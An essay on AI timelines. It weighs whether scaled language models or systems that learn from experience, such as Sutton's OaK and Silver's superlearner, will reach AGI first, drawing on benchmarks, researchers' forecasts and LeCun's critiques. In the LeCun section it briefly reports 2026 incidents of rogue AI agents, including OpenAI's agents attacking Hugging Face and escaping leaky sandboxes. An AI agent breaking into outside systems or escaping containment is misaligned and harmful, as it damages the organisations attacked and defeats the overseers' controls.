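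METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* seems to show a second acceleration. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central finding is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up once, by about the same factor, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working a year later than OpenAI did. If so, a new method gives each company a single increase in speed, and the trend is fast but not compounding.

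The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment, and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra reached 100% when it ran in software adapted to OpenAI's models.

The Remote Labor Index uses tasks that are closer to a job. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase is large, but the best system still falls short on most projects.

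METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that her median forecast in January was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

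In November METR published a new round of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot.

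Two reanalyses suggest that the direction of this trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means some of the early progress was less impressive than the plot made it look, but the same correction doesn't apply to progress on longer tasks.

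The companies also have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its in-house index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained network into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. If they are right, the language-model route would no longer depend on scaling laws continuing to hold.

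### Absorbing new ideas

Scott Alexander says an advance as large as the transformer could come soon, but that doesn't settle who would make it. Readers of his *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argued that AI companies have little reason to put their full effort into finding a new method while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would all start searching at once, with far more money and researchers than anyone had when the transformer appeared. One reader added that this might never happen, because scaling could reach AGI first.

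Alexander's argument is strong on timing but weaker on which kind of system will come first. If the search succeeds and OpenAI builds AGI around a new learning algorithm, with no pretrained language network at its core, an existing company will have reached AGI first, but not through language models. The argument favours language models only if engineers can attach the new idea to them.

Language-model companies have changed their methods before. OpenAI and Anthropic both added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to networks they had already pretrained. Their size may also help them find new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, splitting a network into specialised parts cuts the computation needed by a factof only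 1.1 at 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A small group might test such an idea, see almost no benefit and drop it, while a company with a large cluster would see it work.

Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to differ on both counts, because it would work on a handful of chips and imitation learning would interfere with it. Past additions don't rule this out, since they were all chosen because they worked with language models.

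### The absence of a rival

No brain-like system has achieved results comparable to those above. If a new approach would improve gradually and publicly, as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, this is good evidence that language models are years ahead.

The absence of a visible rival to language models is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects none until shortly before brain-like AGI arrives. An observer in 2026 would therefore see no rival whether he is right or wrong. The absence still matters for timing, since each year without a rival gives language models another year to reach AGI first.

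### Work the models still fail at

The index scores look less decisive beside results on ordinary office work. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch ran the tests because benchmarks tend to include only work that is easy to grade, and companies sometimes train for them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standard Epoch applies to its own staff.

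Newer models did not pass either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An employee with those habits would need a manager to check everything, and the definition of AGI used here excludes that kind of help.

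METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from index scores gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The internal data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated figure is 133 and 177 times as long. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model from any company with each company's own. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

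Naam addresses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at some length were impossible as stated, no system could reach the 80% threshold at that length, however capable. But impossible tasks would not explain why Epoch's graders found so much wrong with the results, since the graders set work their colleagues do routinely.

Reliability is a separate problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%.

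Small error rates compound over a long project. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the system never notices a mistake, it completes 50 steps without an error only 22% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so 95% of the time. A system that catches its own mistakes does much better than these figures, which is why the preference for its own output that Epoch observed does so much harm.

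### Missing algorithms and unfinished engineering

If more training or better software reduces a limitation of language models, the remaining gap is probably unfinished engineering. A missing algorithm is a more plausible explanation when the limitation persists even as the rest of the system improves.

ARC-AGI-3 looks like an engineering problem, since changing the surrounding software raised the same model's score from 70% to 100%. So does much of the freelance work, where the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months without a new kind of learning algorithm. Visual perception is probably an engineering problem too. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped with it far less than with text. Better training on images might reduce these errors, even though more reasoning can't correct an image the model has misread.

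It is harder to tell whether ordinary development will improve judgment. There is no obvious way to reward it with RLVR, because no program can check whether a research question is worth asking, and Epoch's two rounds gave mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, even though the newer model scores higher on the capability index. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82% over the same interval. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, ordinary development can improve judgment considerably, but a model with a higher index score won't necessarily have better judgment.

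The strongest candidate for a missing algorithm is lasting learning on the job. An Epoch employee whose draft is heavily corrected will usually write a better one next month. A deployed model can keep notes on the corrections, but its weights don't change. These tests barely measure this difference, because they score separate tasks and don't let the system build on months of experience. The index could keep rising 14 points a year without showing whether language models can learn this way.

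## The case that learning from experience will replace learning from text

Many researchers in reinforcement learning think that learning on the job, which language models lack, is central to intelligence. Their argument does not depend on a theory of the cortex. In their view, a system becomes intelligent by acting, observing what follows and adjusting, for as long as it runs. Text records what people learned that way, and these researchers expect a machine that depends on it to run out of things to learn.

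### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human expertise by a large margin. The two he named are search, which tries many possible moves or solutions and compares them, and learning, which adjusts a program using data or experience. In a two-year project on a fixed computer, a researcher may do best by building in expert knowledge, such as rules of thumb about good chess positions. But as computation gets cheaper, a cruder program that uses more of it soon plays better.

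People who favour scaling language models often cite Sutton's essay in support of their view. A blog post, *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, links to one writer's articles presenting GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3 as evidence for the lesson. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that language models are both a positive and a negative example of it. They are a positive example because predicting internet text let engineers use far more computation than before. But he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually, because the internet is finite and the world is vastly bigger.

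Both readings fit the essay, because pretraining is a learning method that scales with computation but also depends on human input. They differ on when the supply of human text starts to limit progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling quickly in 2026, so the supply of text had not stopped progress by November of that year.

Companies also add to their supply of training data with synthetic data, which is generated by programs. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argues that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asks who would produce it if every engineer at the big AI companies went on holiday. That argument has become weaker since language models began doing some of the companies' research. Javed's other example is more convincing. To train a drone to navigate by echo, as a bat does, engineers would first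 have to work out what the right data looks like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could start before anyone had worked that out.

### The Era of Experience

In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, set out a programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarises their history of the previous decade as three eras: simulation, which produced AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising with a formal proof checker.

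The paper proposes four changes. One is that an agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot has separate conversations and its weights stay the same across them. The agent could then act today to bring about a result next year.

An agent that learns from experience would observe and act on the world directly through sensors, instruments and software, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with a person.

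Rewards would also be grounded in outcomes. Human raters usually judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, before anyone has acted on it. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would depend on how the cake turned out, rather than on whether the recipe looked good to a rater.

Finally, an agent that learns from experience could develop ways of reasoning other than human language, and keep whichever best predicted the consequences of its actions. Today's models reason in words because they learned from human text.

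Language-model companies have already made some progress towards grounded rewards and grounded actions with RLVR and coding agents. They have made much less progress towards learning from a continuous stream of experience.

Grounded rewards are also the least finished part of the proposal. Silver and Sutton suggest combining a high-level objective that represents what people want with a lower-level function that selects measured signals and turns them into a reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that the paper doesn't explain how this would work. Suppose a user wants to get fitter and the agent can measure sleep, heart rate and steps. Someone or something has to decide whether walking more but sleeping worse counts as improvement, and revise that decision if the user falls ill.

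### The interview with Patel

In September 2025 Sutton argued against language models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world.

Sutton also argued that a language model has no ground truth. An agent that predicts a door will open when pushed can push it and see whether the prediction was right. In pretraining, a model learns what a person said in some situation, which is not necessarily the right thing to say. And when a user's reply is unlike anything the model would have predicted, the model learns nothing lasting from it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton described his alternative as "You try things, you see what works."

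His complaints about goals and ground truth apply to pretraining, but much less to a model later trained for months with RLVR, where the goal is to pass tests that serve as a kind of ground truth. His complaint about surprise applies to any model whose weights don't change during use.

Patel replied that October in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He sees imitation and reinforcement learning as points on a continuum, and compares human data to the fossil fuels that civilisation needed before it could build renewable energy. The mechanics of RLVR support him. If every attempt at a task fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would almost never succeed at a programming task. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for the model to start earning rewards.

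Patel also conceded a good deal in his reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). Notes on the reply record his estimate that a model learns about one bit from an episode of tens of thousands of tokens, because it finds out only whether it succeeded. Animals get far more information from their surroundings. In a sense, pretraining also provides far more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's code, 30,000 tokens contain about 33,000 bits that the model failed to predict.

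Most of those bits may be worthless, though. In a debate that Patel hosted in September 2026, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argued that imitation makes a model match every token of a demonstration, including many that don't matter, while the single bit from a reward concerns exactly what matters. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, reports that he also credited much of the apparent success of reinforcement learning to an earlier stage of training on synthetic reasoning, which he estimated brings a model 80% of the way. If he is right, learning from experience in 2026 still mostly refines what models have learned by imitation.

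### How OaK would work

Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as model-based reinforcement learning in which every component learns continually. The system also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far one new example can move that weight.

The agent first constructs features, which are signals computed from its observations. A robot might develop a feature that is active whenever the robot is beside its charger. The agent ranks its features by usefulness and turns each of the best ones into a subtask, such as "get to the charger".

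The agent then learns an option for each subtask. An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. For example, the option "go to the charger" covers thousands of motor commands and ends on arrival. Next, the agent learns a model of the option, which predicts where the agent will be when the option ends and how much reward it will collect on the way.

Planning uses these models to compare options without trying them. In the standard form, the agent updates its estimate v of how good it is to be in state s by

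v(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) v(s′) ]

where r(s, o) is the predicted reward during option o, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in state s′, with a discount for delay included. Say reaching the charger is worth 10 and ending up anywhere else is worth nothing. Going by the corridor costs 2 and works 90% of the time, so it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Taking the lift costs 1 and works 60% of the time, which makes it worth 5, so the robot should take the corridor. The agent can build further features on what it has learned and go round again, until it is planning in steps as large as flying to another city.

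Nobody has shown the whole cycle working at scale. Researchers have learned options for given subtasks, modelled them and planned with them in small artificial worlds. Sutton and his colleagues have also published continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly adding units with random weights. When Sutton presented OaK, he marked some steps as apparently done and others as needing reliable continual deep learning first, and for one part he had many ideas but no specific proposal.

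He told Sequoia Capital that the field has no instance of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed's narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself is easier to defend, because MuZero plans one move at a time.

Sutton hopes to have much better continual deep learning within a couple of years. In the longer term, Oak Lab, which he and Javed founded in July 2026, aims to build a trillion-weight agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current memory chips. Sutton reasons that if computing per watt doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version should be possible today. That is roughly the power draw of three H100 chips, which is even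 less hardware than Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need. Oak Lab has not yet demonstrated such an agent.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has far more funding. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The company aims to build what Silver calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes a system that would discover everything for itself, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation."

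Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Silver is planning to use much more computing power than Byrnes's ten H100s. His six new "cofounders" include Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar and was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research.

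Kahn's September report covers money, people and computing, and mentions no system or result. The lack of results is only weak evidence against Ineffable, which was then ten months old. Its staff's record is stronger evidence that they can make reinforcement learning work, but even AlphaStar started from human games. Ineffable intends to do without human examples, in a much wider world than StarCraft II.

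### From games to open-ended work

Learning from experience is easier for a program that plays Go than for one that runs a business. The Go program has the exact rules, so it can simulate any move before playing it. It soon gets the result of each game, and it can play millions of games without doing any harm. The business program has no exact rules for how customers will behave, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and failures can bankrupt the company, which limits how many it can learn from.

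Experience provides more feedback when each task is short. AlphaStar had 13,300 years of practice, which is over 450 million games if a game lasts 15 minutes, each with a clear result. If a business project takes three months and produces one result, the same amount of experience produces 53,200 results. A company could run many projects at once, but it would have to pay for all of them.

Simulation is the obvious remedy, but David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Era of Experience" together, seem to disagree about it. In its announcement, Sequoia describes the agent at Ineffable, Silver's company, as learning "in a world built to teach it". Sutton thinks any world that people program will be tiny compared with the real one and will leave out things as important as what other people are thinking. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it whenever reality differs.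 This would avoid the limits of a programmed world, but it depends on the part of OaK that nobody has gotten to work.

Sutton groups mathematics with Go, although it looks more open-ended, because a proof checker such as Lean specifies exactly what each step does. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and is therefore incapable of real discovery. Five months later, Claude supplied the decisive idea for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutton's claim is wrong about language models as companies now build them, with reinforcement learning and a checker to evaluate their output. It might still be true of a network trained only to imitate, but nobody proposes to reach AGI with one.

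The Riemann proof doesn't show how a model could learn where no checker exists. One early answer is to retrain models on data from the people using them, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor do. In the September debate Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that Cursor updates and tests one of these models, Composer, every five hours and discards any version that fails to improve. Javed accepts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, since it pools data from thousands of users and can't teach one user's copy something specific. Users also judge code within seconds, and nobody has a comparable supply of judgements on business strategies or research programmes.

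### Replacement or second stage

Silver's plan, if it works, would produce AGI with no language model in it. Sutton and Javed's position is less clear-cut. Sutton told Sequoia that language models "might be at risk" once an architecture like his succeeds. But Javed said in the same conversation that engineers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that he objects to stopping the learning afterwards. He doubts that anyone can add Oak Lab's methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He suggests using those methods to train a new foundation model from the start.

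A model that used Sutton's algorithm would still be language-model-based AGI, under the definition used here, if its abilities depended on what it had learned from human text. If it learned from experience alone, it would probably count as brain-like, because the algorithm is close to what Byrnes thinks the brain does, even though Sutton treats animals only as an inspiration.

Javed expects the large companies to leave this to others, because a new method would perform worse than their products before it performed better, and they can't accept that. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 but still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

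The Bitter Lesson is about which methods win in the end, and the history of Go shows that a different method can succeed first. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from experience alone, without human games, was far stronger, but it appeared about a year and a half later, in October 2017.

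## Researchers who say that scaling alone will not be enough

Sutton and Silver want to build AI around experience instead of text. Other prominent researchers also think today's models lack something, but most of them would keep the language model and add to it. They include Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI); Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind; Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; and Dwarkesh Patel. But Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a dead end.

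The claim that AGI needs new ideas is weaker than the claim that language models are a dead end. If OpenAI reached AGI by adding a new learning rule to a pretrained language model, it would have needed a new idea, but the result would still be language-model-based AGI. Language models are a dead end only if no such addition works. A list of things current models can't do is therefore good evidence that new ideas are needed, but it supports LeCun's dead-end claim only if there is also some reason why engineers can't add what is missing.

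| Speaker | What is missing | Do language models remain part of it? | Date given for AGI | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Reliable generalisation | Left open | 5 to 20 years | No new date |
| Hassabis, December 2025 and January 2026 | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs | Yes, at least as a key component | 50% by 2030 | No new date |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Continual learning, computer use and more | Yes, as the base | About ten years | Much higher opinion of agents, no new date |
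| Patel, December 2025 | Learning on the job | Probably | 10 to 20 years | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| LeCun, July 2026 | Understanding of the physical world | No | In 2024, "years", if not a decade | No new date |

The dates are not strictly comparable. Sutskever's is for a system that learns as well as a person but may know very little when it starts. Patel's is for one that could automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

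### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever told Reuters in late 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining is only one part of how companies develop AI. In December, Sutskever told NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing and there is only one internet (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He wasn't predicting a halt to AI, and went on to discuss agents, synthetic data and a path to superintelligence, according to the outline in *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver* (2024).

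Sutskever's forecast held up until February 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly. Before then, most of the company's progress had come from training done after pretraining, much as CFG's reply would suggest. If Sutskever meant that a shortage of text would soon end progress in pretraining, he was wrong. But better algorithms seem to explain more of the recent gains than size does, which is consistent with his qualifier "as we know it".

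Sutskever's diagnosis had changed by November 2025. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he thought mattered more than any shortage of data. He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks language models are like the first student, but more extreme, because companies collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that researchers choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

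Sutskever argues from human learning that a better method exists. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so a child's quick progress in those skills might come from inherited structure. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution had no time to prepare them for those. He infers that people have a better general learning method, and he treats this as proof that one can be built. He says one obstacle could be that neurons do more computation than researchers think. That would be a bigger problem for Byrnes's gaming-card estimate than for SSI, which can pay for large clusters.

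This is close to Byrnes's argument from the existence of people, but Sutskever doesn't say that the method will come from neuroscience. He has ideas about the principle but declined to describe them. He also didn't rule out language models, and listed a "souped-up" form of pretraining as one option for the next stage.

In the same interview he predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Within days he qualified this on X, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). Rising benchmark scores therefore can't count against him, but it would count against him if a model learned an unfamiliar job as quickly and reliably as a new employee.

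SSI now plans to scale up its own research. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in the company and would supply chips to increase SSI's computing power tenfold, and quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. If the headline is right about the type of product, Sutskever's alternative to scaling may also be a language model.

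### Keeping the language model and adding to it

Hassabis is the clearest example of a researcher who wants both more scaling and new breakthroughs. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that companies must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because the scaled-up systems will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He guesses that AGI will also take one or two more advances as large as the transformer or AlphaGo. At Davos the following month, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He counts a system as AGI only if it has all the cognitive abilities that people have, including scientific invention.

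Karpathy judges agents by whether he would give them the work of an employee or an intern. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he told Patel that he wouldn't, because they lacked continual learning, handled images and other non-text input too poorly, and couldn't use a computer well enough. He thought all of this could be fixed in about ten years. He said the figure was an intuition, formed over some 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out.

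Karpathy has a practical reason for starting from language models. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. The agent began with no knowledge, so it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, almost never earned a reward and learned very little. Companies now successfully train agents for the same job by starting from a language model. Karpathy concluded that the field had pursued agents too early and first needed the representations that language models learn.

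This is also why he resists copying animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built that ability in, and nobody is going to rerun evolution. Training a model to imitate internet text is a cruder way to get a similar starting point. He would then like to remove much of the model's memorised knowledge and keep the part that solves problems, which he calls a "cognitive core". He thinks a transformer may be something like a piece of cortical tissue, but a model with a cognitive core distilled from human text would still be language-model-based AGI.

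Within months Karpathy had changed his mind about agents. He wrote that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, solving problems by itself. Three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes a wider shift of opinion among experts at around the same time. Karpathy's complaint about continual learning still stands, because being better at programming does not make an agent improve at its job from month to month. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes him as saying that a solution is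 "three or four or five" big papers away.

Patel emphasizes this gap the most. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, next week's task will be different, and nobody is going to build a training pipeline for each one. He argues that people are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few remarks and some practice.

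Patel then points to the training environments that AI companies pay for, which teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't near if they won't. But a company might reasonably train a skill once that millions of users will need, even if its model could learn it on the job, and Patel grants this for common tools. His argument is stronger for skills that belong to one workplace, which is where he thinks most of the difficulty lies.

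In that essay, Patel expected companies to release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and human-level continual learning to take perhaps another 5 to 10 years. He has since shortened his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he still thinks the same capability is missing. Someone who agrees with him about that need not think the capability is far away.

Some researchers don't accept that anything is missing. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks continual learning is a distraction for researchers and that larger systems will end up with something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Hassabis, Karpathy and Patel disagree with him, but they don't agree with LeCun either.

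### LeCun's dead-end claim

LeCun gave his current version of the argument at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but not a route to real intelligence. His company, AMI, is building world models that are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that intelligent behaviour requires lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that language models had these only in a primitive form, if at all.

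At the summit he argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. He compared this with a training set of 30 trillion tokens, which at 3 bytes each is about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes.

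The two amounts are nearly equal, so the calculation can't show that text is too small a source. LeCun's argument also requires that video contain something essential that text lacks. That is plausible for a robot that loads a dishwasher, but less plausible for running a company or proving theorems, since people blind from birth do intellectual work as well as anyone. AGI as defined here covers only intellectual work, so even if LeCun is right about household robots, he could be wrong about which route will lead to AGI first.

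At Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that in three to five years nobody would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. The earliest date on that forecast is January 2028. In December 2026, language models were still at the centre of every leading system.

In October 2026, LeCun called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and said he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, which included an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said that the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Even if he is right about the sandboxes, this doesn't support his claim that language models are a dead end. Breaking into another organisation's systems takes a long series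 of steps that have to work, and LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that they must fail at long series of steps.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun set out that argument in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has the same chance e of taking the answer off course, that errors are independent of each other, and that an answer which has gone wrong never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

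P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the probability P that an answer is correct is about 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004%, or one in 23,000, after 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

The algebra is correct, but neither of the last two assumptions holds. Errors cluster, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. A model that makes no errors on nine questions out of ten, and errs on 10% of tokens on the tenth, still averages a 1% error rate per token, yet 90% of its answers are perfect however long they are.

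Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Say that once an answer has gone wrong, the model has a chance r of noticing and repairing the mistake at each step. Over a long answer, the share of the time it spends on course settles at

r / (r + e)

If e is 1% and r is 10%, the result is 91%, whether the answer is 1,000 tokens long or a million. LeCun's formula is the special case where r is zero.

Reasoning models do recover from errors. In their long chains of working, they often stop, reject a step and go back. They generally do better on hard problems when they write more, whereas LeCun's formula implies that they should do worse. If a model solves half of a set of problems with 30,000 tokens of working each, the formula implies that it makes only one error in about 43,000 tokens. It is much more likely that the model makes many errors and catches most of them.

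The argument still serves as a warning about work in which mistakes are hard to notice. If r is only 0.1%, the model is on course 9% of the time. The proof checker Lean rejected every faulty step in the Riemann proof, which made r very high. Sutskever describes the opposite case, in which a user points out a bug, the model apologises and introduces another, and when the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that r is still low for judgment. But this limit applies to particular models and tasks, and training can raise r, so the argument doesn't show that language models as a class must fail.

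### The AAAI survey

The most widely cited evidence that other researchers share LeCun's view is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel convened by its president published the results in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but these respondents chose to reply, and academics may see the matter differently from people who train the largest models.

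The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, so Hassabis could answer "unlikely" and still expect a language model to be a key component of AGI. The result therefore supports the claim that new ideas are needed, but it doesn't show how many researchers think language models are a dead end. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" also meant models from before most of the growth in reinforcement learning and before the agents that changed Karpathy's mind. Some of what respondents thought was missing may since have become part of the current approach.

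### Who gains from which answer

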